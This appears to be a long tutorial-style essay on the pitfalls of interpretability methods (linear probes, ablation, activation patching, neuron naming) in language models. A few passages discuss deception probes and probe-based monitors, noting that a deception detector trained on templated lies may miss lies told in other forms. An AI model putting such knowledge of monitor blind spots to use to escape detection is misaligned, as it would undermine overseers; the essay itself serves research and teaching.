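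Othello-GPT shows how much can depend on the choice of probe. It is a small transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves from the list of earlier moves, without being given the board. Its creators trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time and probes with a hidden layer only 1.7%, so the model seemed to store the board in a non-linear form. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found that the labels were the problem. The model predicts moves for both players, and it records whether a square holds a piece belonging to the player about to move. That player alternates between black and white, so the direction for "black" reverses with every move and no single linear probe can follow it. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", linear probes were nearly perfect. Nanda suspects that the hidden-layer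 probe had combined "whose turn is it" with "whose piece is it" to compute the colours.

Nanda also reversed the "mine" direction for single squares, and the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The evidence came from a handful of cases, and the intervention needed some tuning. Still, a student who had stopped at the first set of probes would have wrongly claimed that the board state was not linearly decodable and that the model represented black and white.

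### Truth directions

ARENA's probing exercises follow *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used short, uncontroversial statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They saved activations mainly at the final full stop, because patching had shown that activations around there affected whether the model answered TRUE or FALSE. *Linear Probes* by davidkimai, a companion page to the ARENA chapter, sums up the argument as "geometry → location → transfer → intervention".

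The geometry comes from a plot by Marks and Tegmark of the two directions along which the activations varied most. Principal component analysis found these directions without using labels, yet true and false statements fell into separate clusters. They had built each dataset so that little except truth varied within it, so whatever differed between true and false statements was bound to stand out. The plot is easy to over-read, because the clusters don't show that this difference is truth. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a line separating true from false statements had the true ones on one side for "x is larger than y" and on the other side for "x is smaller than y".

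Transfer tests narrow this down by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect plausibility, because true sentences also tend to be likely. Truth and the model's probability for the text correlated at 0.85 in plain statements about cities, but at −0.63 in negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in France"). Marks and Tegmark trained separate probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance at picking out true statements where truth and likelihood diverged. Probes trained on number comparisons in both directions scored above 95% on Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models. That result is hard to explain by plausibility or topic, but the probes could still be tracking what people commonly believe rather than truth.

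For the interventions, Marks and Tegmark added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the answer moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treated a false statement like a true one, or the reverse. They compared logistic regression with a simpler method that draws a line from the average false activation to the average true one. These are some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

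| Training data and method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Likely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods classified the test statements about equally well, but one direction moved the answers several times as far as the other, so accuracy was a poor guide to which direction mattered. More surprisingly, the direction for likely text in the last row moved the answers a long way although it detects truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark left this partly unexplained, but they point out that all the interventions used Spanish vocabulary, where truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95. The interventions therefore can't show by themselves that a direction represents truth rather than plausibility. The evidence for that comes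 from the transfer tests, which can't show that the model uses the direction.

### How far truth and deception probes generalise

Early results on transfer were encouraging. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets with a LLaMA-2 chat model, and 36% of those from the middle and later layers "recovered" more than 80% of the accuracy on other datasets. Recovered accuracy is the probe's accuracy divided by the best accuracy of any probe trained on the target dataset. If that best accuracy were 62%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would recover 81%. A commenter raised this problem, and the post's author replied that the best accuracies had looked sensible but were not in the write-up.

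More recent work has found less transfer between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes from seven datasets and found their directions largely at right angles to one another. Training on a mixture of tasks did not fix the failures to transfer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that whether a probe handles negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, which fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that truth probes transferred better in larger models.

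Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show how this can mislead someone doing an exercise. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On held-out statements of the same form, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, ranking almost every false statement above every true one. They seem to have learned something like "this city and this country belong together", which gives the wrong answer when the statement contains "not". Only probes from the middle layers onwards handled negation well. Probes for arithmetic became accurate later still,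 and telling the model to judge correctness also changed the directions the probes found.

A student who probed each layer and picked the first with near-perfect test accuracy would have chosen one of the bad layers. The usual split into training and test data would not have revealed the problem, because both halves came from the same template.

Probes for deception have the same weakness. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's honest and false answers about geography perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history. The test covered only 12 facts per subject, and the false answers followed a common template. *Rift* concedes that the probe may have learned the template's surface form rather than anything specific to deception. Testing on new subjects rules out cues that depend on the subject, but ruling out the others would require eliciting lies in a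 different way. The ARENA companion page also warns that tone or moral content can be mistaken for deception.

### Information the model has but doesn't need

Even when a probe finds the right property in a form the model could use, that doesn't show the model relies on it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task and the models almost certainly didn't rely on it. The researchers then probed the trained models for tense, using sentences in both tenses, where guessing would score 50%. In one recurrent model the probe reached 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same model had trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Probes for the grammatical number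 of the subject and the object gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on another task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, the accuracy for tense in that model fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and nearly the same whether or not tense varied in the training data. They also created a task in which the model only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and added the letter "c" to half the strings as noise. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states kept less of the irrelevant information, which suggests that some of it survives because the hidden state has room for it.

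In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from a model's activations and checked what the model lost. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting many directions harms the model regardless of what they contain, so they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT identified the right word about 94% of the time.

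| Property removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence that the model uses that information, because removing it did far more harm than removing random directions. A probe for the start of a phrase was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing that information did no harm. The dependency result looks the most dramatic but is the least informative, because removing dependency information meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 at random was nearly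 as destructive.

Elazar and colleagues said only that phrase boundaries were not in use "at this part of the model". These figures are for the last layer, with BERT able to see the word it had to identify. When they hid the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. Removal from the middle layers had a larger effect. A student who shortened the finding to "BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries" would be making the opposite overclaim.

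In some current models, too, information can be decoded even though the model may make little use of it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover a concept's parent category in four models. The linear directions had a fairly strong influence on the predicted words in two Llama models, but often had little in Qwen3 14B.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features aligned with a truth probe were also the ones that affected the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions wrongly, and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few features from a large learned set. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's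 True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing features in both groups flipped 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random ones. When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%.

The difference is modest, and the selection partly guarantees it, because the shared features were chosen for their influence on the answer. The paper describes the probe-only features as altering the probe's readout "without changing behavior". That is an overstatement, because those features flipped six to eight times as many answers as random ones.

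### When the corrective rule misleads

Good courses teach students to follow a probe with an intervention. Bau Lab's tutorial divides the possible outcomes into four cases and interprets each one. Using these interpretations is clearly better than trusting the probe alone, but each case has at least one other possible explanation.

| Probe | Intervention | The tutorial's reading | What else could give this result |
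|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Changes the output | Present and used | The edit moved something correlated with the property, as with likely text and truth |
| Succeeds | No effect | Present but not used | The edit left the information in place, or the model uses it at another layer or on other inputs |
| Fails | Changes the output | Used but not linearly accessible | The labels don't match the model's own categories, as in Othello-GPT |
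| Fails | No effect | Absent, or the wrong place to look | The labels are wrong, or the probe had too little data |

The second row matters most here because a careful student will use it to avoid overclaiming. The tutorial advises changing the activation along the probe's direction and concluding that the information is "merely present" if the output stays the same. This assumes that changing that one direction changes all of the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example where this fails. Suppose an activation stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y). The original probe no longer works, but a new probe can read y from the second number, and so can the rest of the model. If the model was already using the second number, its output won't change, and the student will report that it doesn't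 use y.

Jiang tested this on models trained to track a property of their input, such as bracket depth or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, deleting the direction reduced one transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although the new probe could still decode the depth perfectly. So a large effect doesn't prove that the model needed the property either, only that it was sensitive to that direction.

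Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, until linear probes failed, and some conclusions reversed. Deleting a single direction from Mamba, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the odd-or-even task, had reduced its accuracy by only 0.02%, partly because its activations hardly varied along the direction the probe had found. Deleting the whole set removed almost all its accuracy, while deleting random sets of the same size did little. By the four-case table, the single-direction result would have counted as "present but not used", even though the model could barely do the task without the whole set.

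The tasks were narrow and the models mostly small, so the same reversal may not be common in large language models. Repeated deletion also targets only what linear probes can find, and it may remove other information too. But retraining the probe takes little compute and helps the student decide what they can claim. If the new probe succeeds, the intervention hasn't tested whether the model needs the information. If it fails and the output still doesn't change, the student has decent evidence that these answers don't depend on linearly readable information about the property at that layer and position. Even then, the model may have copied the information elsewhere before the edit.

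In the first row of the table, the tutorial's example of agreement is that patching layer 8 "transfers concept X", but patching a whole layer also transfers everything else in it. This can easily mislead, as when Quirke's control patch moved the answer as much as the supposedly meaningful one. Editing a narrower direction isn't always safer, since the edit can work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

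The same notes teach TCAV, a method that measures the fraction of examples for which the model's output would rise if its activation moved slightly along a concept's direction. They say a score of 0.82 means that 82% of examples "use" the concept. But the score describes the response to a small change in activation, and a model can respond to a change that its own computation never produces. The notes do later advise students to confirm a high score with an intervention.

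### When decodability is enough

None of this counts against a probe used only for detection. In one ARENA exercise, students train probes to flag high-stakes requests using the model's activations, and evaluate them by AUROC. If the aim is to route such requests to a human reviewer, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. Nor does it matter whether the probe computes part of the answer itself, as long as it stays accurate on new requests. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar exception for activations that will be input to another system, where the practical question is what information they contain, regardless of how it got there.

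A correlated cue can even be good enough if the correlation holds where the monitor will run, so results on generalisation matter most here. A deception monitor that has learned the template of its training examples will score very well in the notebook but may miss every lie told in another form. The test data have to resemble the inputs the monitor will receive, including ones that weren't written from a template.

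AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the target is. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are high-stakes, and the probe catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. That makes 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged requests are high-stakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a review takes and how much harm a miss would do. A student who reports these figures for a stated kind of request is making a claim about a detector, which the test data can fully support. If the student then uses the same direction to change the model's behaviour, they need causal evidence again. Marks and Tegmark's logistic-regression probe for cities classified statements well but moved the smaller model's answers by less than a fifth of the full distance.

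## Ablation and patching: when a change in output is taken to reveal a component's role

Ablation and patching can support claims about cause because they change activations, whereas a probe only reads them. If a learner removes a head on the Mary and John prompt and the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the removal caused the fall. The learner may then write that the head is responsible for two thirds of the answer. Had the difference stayed at 3, the learner might have written that the head plays no part. Either conclusion could be wrong, because the size of the change also depends on what replaced the head's output and how the rest of the network responded.

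### What replaces the activation

If a head's output is h on the original prompt and the learner replaces it with h′, the effect is

effect = LD(h) − LD(h′)

where LD is the logit difference after all later layers have recomputed. The common methods differ in the choice of h′ and in which run receives it.

| Method | What the learner inserts | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros, into the original run | The loss of everything the head writes, including parts that never vary |
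| Mean ablation | The head's average over a reference set of prompts, into the original run | The loss of whatever sets this prompt apart from that average |
| Resample ablation, or noising | The head's value on an altered prompt, into the original run | Whether losing the difference between the two prompts breaks the behaviour |
| Denoising | The head's value on the original prompt, into the altered run | Whether supplying that difference restores the behaviour |

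The terms "noising" and "denoising" come from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), and neither procedure requires random noise.

Zeroing a head can do damage unrelated to the head's function. Suppose a head writes 10 in some direction on every prompt, plus or minus 0.1 depending on who is giving. A later layer has learned to subtract the 10, so it normally works with values of 0.1 or −0.1. If the learner zeroes the head, that layer gets −10, which is 100 times larger than anything it received in training, and the model may no longer answer correctly. The same would happen if the head carried no information about names. Mean ablation leaves the 10 in place and removes only the part that varies. In their work on the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues gave this reason for avoiding zero ablation, which they found gave noisy results.

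The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary task prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

With resampling, the learner can choose which information to change. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt tests where it handles the language. Anything the two prompts share stays the same. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's can't find a component that makes the answer a country,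 so a null result isn't evidence that no such component exists.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, partly because patching tends to keep the model closer to its usual states. Patching doesn't guarantee this, because a patched run combines one head's output on one prompt with other heads' outputs on another, which perhaps no real prompt would produce.

### Two components that share a job

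Even a perfectly clean removal can mislead. Suppose two components, a and b, both have the value 1, and removing a component sets it to 0.

| Output | Both present | a removed | b removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum of a and b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of a and b | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose two components each have the value 1, and removing one sets its value to 0. If the output is the maximum of the two values, removing either component changes nothing, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. A learner who tests components one at a time would conclude that neither does anything, although together they produce the whole output. If the output is the minimum, removing either one takes it to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both. If the output is the average, each removal lowers it by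 0.5, and the separate effects do add up to the total. A component can therefore have a role even when removing it alone changes nothing, and its separate effect can't be read as its share of the total.

Noising and denoising also give different results here. Suppose both components are 0 in the altered run, and the learner restores one of them to 1. The maximum returns to 1, but the minimum stays at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as testing whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as testing whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Each component is therefore sufficient but not necessary under the maximum, and necessary but not sufficient under the minimum.

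Explanations of patching often blur this distinction. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes copying an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output doesn't change, it concludes that "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". But the output would also stay the same if the activation held half of the information and the model needed both halves. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) makes the opposite mistake. It treats a successful restoration as a sign that the activation "encodes information critical for the task". But when the output is the maximum of the components' contributions, the model can do without any single component that restores it.

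Sufficiency is also a weaker finding than it sounds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects what the head copied. A learner who used noising instead would find the head, the neuron and both word vectors. In the extreme case, restoring the residual stream at the final position after the last layer always restores the answer completely, so the learner can't infer from that result where the model computed it.

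### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

Real models contain components that behave much like the maximum. The circuit that Wang and colleagues published for the Mary and John task has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Five of these heads are the ones already described that attend from the final "to" to "Mary". Three are Name Mover Heads, which copy that name to the output, and two are Negative Name Movers, which lower its logit. Four S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from "John".

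Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers by path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen routes only. When they changed just what each head sends to the output without passing through other heads, the three Name Movers stood out as the main contributors to the right answer. They then removed all three completely, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had taken over the Name Movers' function. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the most direct influence after the removal and called them Backup Name Movers. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like Name Movers, but the rest varied more, including two that attended equally to both names. A student who saw only the 5% figure might reasonably conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter, although they contribute most to the answer in the intact model.

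Redundancy also makes it hard to judge a whole circuit. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model. The less complete circuit therefore looked more faithful, probably because it left out some heads that help and others that hurt, and their effects offset each other. Its gaps became visible when they removed the same additional heads from both the circuit and the model, and the model often performed much better. The full circuit passed most of these tests, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

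The best evidence that the account is at least partly right comes from testing a prediction on new sentences. If the model avoids repeated names, repeating the correct answer, "Mary", should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

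### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let all later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because removing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

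Later layers compensated in two ways. In some cases another attention layer contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when an earlier layer had stopped raising it. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

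An attention layer that takes over the missing layer's job is a backup, but a feed-forward layer that reduces its own effect on the output is not. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where almost all of it came from the feed-forward layers. So a student who finds a small total effect and a large direct effect can report compensation, but needs to check the later layers before calling it a backup.

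Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness. McGrath and colleagues think their result disproves this, because their model was trained without dropout. The result shows that dropout isn't required, but dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2. Heimersheim and Nanda note that compensation is usually incomplete, so removing an important component still tends to have a visible effect. The 5% figure for the Name Movers shows that a visible effect isn't guaranteed.

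### Changing two components at once

A learner can detect such interactions by removing both components together. If f(a, b) is the output, the interaction is

I = f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0)

Let f(a, b) be the output when two components have values a and b, where 0 means the component is removed. The interaction between them is f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0). This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if f is the maximum, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if it is the minimum, and 0 if it is the average. An experimenter who removes components only one at a time never measures f(0, 0), so in general can't tell whether the interaction is negative, positive or zero.

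Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study the harder case in which one component feeds another. Patching the earlier component makes the later one recompute, while patching the later component leaves the earlier one at its original value, so neither run shows whether the later component would have the same effect once the earlier one had changed. In 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, they predicted an interaction from how the earlier layer influences the later one. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of this interaction was more than ten times as large when they patched both layers together.

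They then tested one S-Inhibition Head and one Name Mover directly. They changed the S-Inhibition Head and compared the output when the Name Mover kept its original value with the output when it was set to a replacement value. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so for this pair the effect did carry over. They found a similar result on 24 new prompts. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive, and a result for one pair of heads can't be assumed to hold for the rest of the circuit.

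### How the method and the metric change the result

In one comparison of denoising experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) altered the second "John" in 500 prompts, either by swapping it for the other name or by adding random noise to its vector. On the original prompts, the Name Movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After the swap, they worked as before, with the two names' roles reversed. With noise, they gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs recovered the whole logit difference after the swap but only about half of it with noise. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

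The results also depended on which words Zhang and Nanda altered. Their experiments missed most of the Name Movers when they altered the second "John", but almost every method found all three when they altered "Mary" and the first "John" instead. A student who tried only one of these alterations might confidently give an incomplete list of the heads involved.

In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject with noise and then patching produced a clear peak in the feed-forward layers around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as when the subject was swapped for another, which left it barely visible. Zhang and Nanda don't call the peak an illusion, and swapping gave the sharper result in some arithmetic tasks. Patching several neighbouring layers together also exaggerated the peak, which should then be attributed to the whole group rather than its middle layer.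 With groups of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

A metric can miss a component's effect. In the swapped prompts, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so a head that works against it could lower that probability by at most 0.03. One of the two Negative Name Movers scored −0.022, which fell short of Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold of about −0.027, though the logit difference did detect it.

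The logit difference can also be misleading, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. In the earlier patching example, the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one. If a patch only damages the model until it gives both names equal logits, the logit difference rises to 0, and the usual formula gives (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. The patch appears to have restored half of the gap, even though it supplied no information about Mary. Plotting the two names' logits separately would reveal this, because the logit for "John" would have fallen while the logit for "Mary" had barely risen.

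### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, editing the model there ought to be the best way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gets right. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's vectors and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored activations around each layer. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer, to make the model give a false answer.

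The correlation between patching results and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and mostly near zero at other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised this to just 94.8%. Average editing scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for patching to explain. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success, including how well the edit carried over to paraphrases.

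The experiments also included erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer out of a noised prompt. The last of these closely resembles the patching experiment, but even there the patching results explained only about 3% more of the variation. One possible explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, which would allow an edit at one layer to override information from others. The study covers short factual prompts and two fairly small models. It shows that where a model carries a fact and where its answer can be changed are different questions, but not that the patching results were wrong. A student who gets a new answer by editing layer 6 has shown only that the answer can be changed there.

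### The subspace illusion

Patching a single direction can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates. Coordinate 1 carries the feature, as 1 or −1, but nothing downstream reads it. Coordinate 2 is read downstream but is always 0 in normal use. The two prompts give activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so this part of the model contributes nothing to the answer in either case.

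Now the learner patches along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, copying from (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The projections of the two activations on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch has changed the output by changing coordinate 2 from 0 to 1. That coordinate never carried the feature, even though the result makes it look as if the learner has found the direction that does. Patching either coordinate alone would not have changed the output, and neither would patching the whole activation, which gives (1, 0).

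Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction meant to capture which of the two names comes first, so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched in the feed-forward part of layer 8 (counting from 0), which contributes little to this task, and in the residual stream just after it. They tested the results on sentences with new names and templates.

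| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward activation, learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without the part ignored downstream | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without the part Name Movers ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

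A fall of more than 100% means the average logit difference now favours the wrong name. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. In the feed-forward layer, the learned direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so a successful patch of this kind can't show that training gave the layer this role.

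They also connected the illusion to fact editing. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to changing an activation along one direction. The change stopped working when they removed the part of that direction that downstream components ignore. This could explain how an edit succeeds at a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the natural variation in activations will usually extend into directions that don't affect later parts of the network, so a sound explanation can involve such directions too. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice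 the second plus the third, which equals x. Copying the third number, which everyone agrees carries the signal, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output, the output reached only 1.8, so the test flagged a direction that both sides accept.

This calculation depends on the length of the vector left after removing the ignored part. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than 1, but the formula for patching along a direction requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5, so the accepted direction passes the test. The "illusory" direction in the same network then passes too, because when the output is a single number, patching the only direction that affects it always copies the whole answer. The toy network therefore can't show whether the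 test works in a real feed-forward layer, whose output has 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% fall is large for one component, since three like it would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on facts, because each direction came from a single pair of facts. Such a direction might produce only one particular answer, and would probably fail on any other fact.

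The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues' own search also found the order of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, where about 70% of answers changed as intended, but found hardly any trace of it in the feed-forward activation. Makelov and colleagues admit that there is no settled definition of a true explanation. They can't strictly rule out that the feed-forward layer contains two meaningful signals that cancel out, though they think it unlikely. Changing the answer by patching a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. A student can check by also patching the whole activation and by repeating the patch without the ignored part of the direction. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, since every update at a position passes through it.

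### Wording that the results support

A report of an ablation or a patch should name the replacement, the prompts and the metric, since changing any of them can change the result. The wording of the conclusion then depends on that result.

| Result | Supported wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1 | "Replacing this head's output with zeros lowered the logit difference by 2 on these prompts" | "This head provides two thirds of the answer" |
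| Noising a head changes nothing | "The model kept its answer without this head's information about the difference between the prompts" | "This head plays no part" |
| Denoising a head restores 0.75 of the gap | "This activation was enough to restore 0.75 of the gap on the altered prompt" | "The model needs this head" or "The answer is stored here" |
| Removing either of two heads changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer | "On these prompts, the model can do without either head but not without both" | "Neither head matters" |
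| Patching a direction changes the answer | "Changing the activation along this direction can change the answer" | "The model represents the feature along this direction" |
| Editing a layer changes a fact | "An edit at this layer can override the model's answer" | "The model stored the fact in this layer" |

A student could write of the Name Movers, "Removing all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, and other heads copied the name in their place." This sentence reports the small effect without treating it as a measure of what the heads do in the intact model.

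## Feature labels and circuits: when a readable account is taken as the mechanism

Ablation and patching measure how much a component matters. Learners usually want to say what it does as well, so they name a feature or draw a circuit that assigns every part a function. When the name or diagram fits the evidence, they can easily forget to ask what else could have produced that evidence. A different name might fit the feature on other texts, and a different circuit might reproduce the same answers. The procedure might even give an equally readable result on a network that has learned nothing.

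### Naming a neuron from its top examples

To name a neuron, a learner typically runs many texts through the model and looks for something in common among those that activate the neuron most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons in BERT's last layer, using the vector BERT computes for a marker at the start of each sentence. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A learner with only the Quora data would probably have called this a song neuron, and nothing in the top examples would have contradicted the name.

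To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the sentences that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons), and some contained random sentences.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern (%) | Only one did (%) |
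|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 | 38 |

Random directions gave readable patterns as often as neurons did, so a readable pattern in a neuron's top ten examples is poor evidence that training gave the neuron a particular meaning. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

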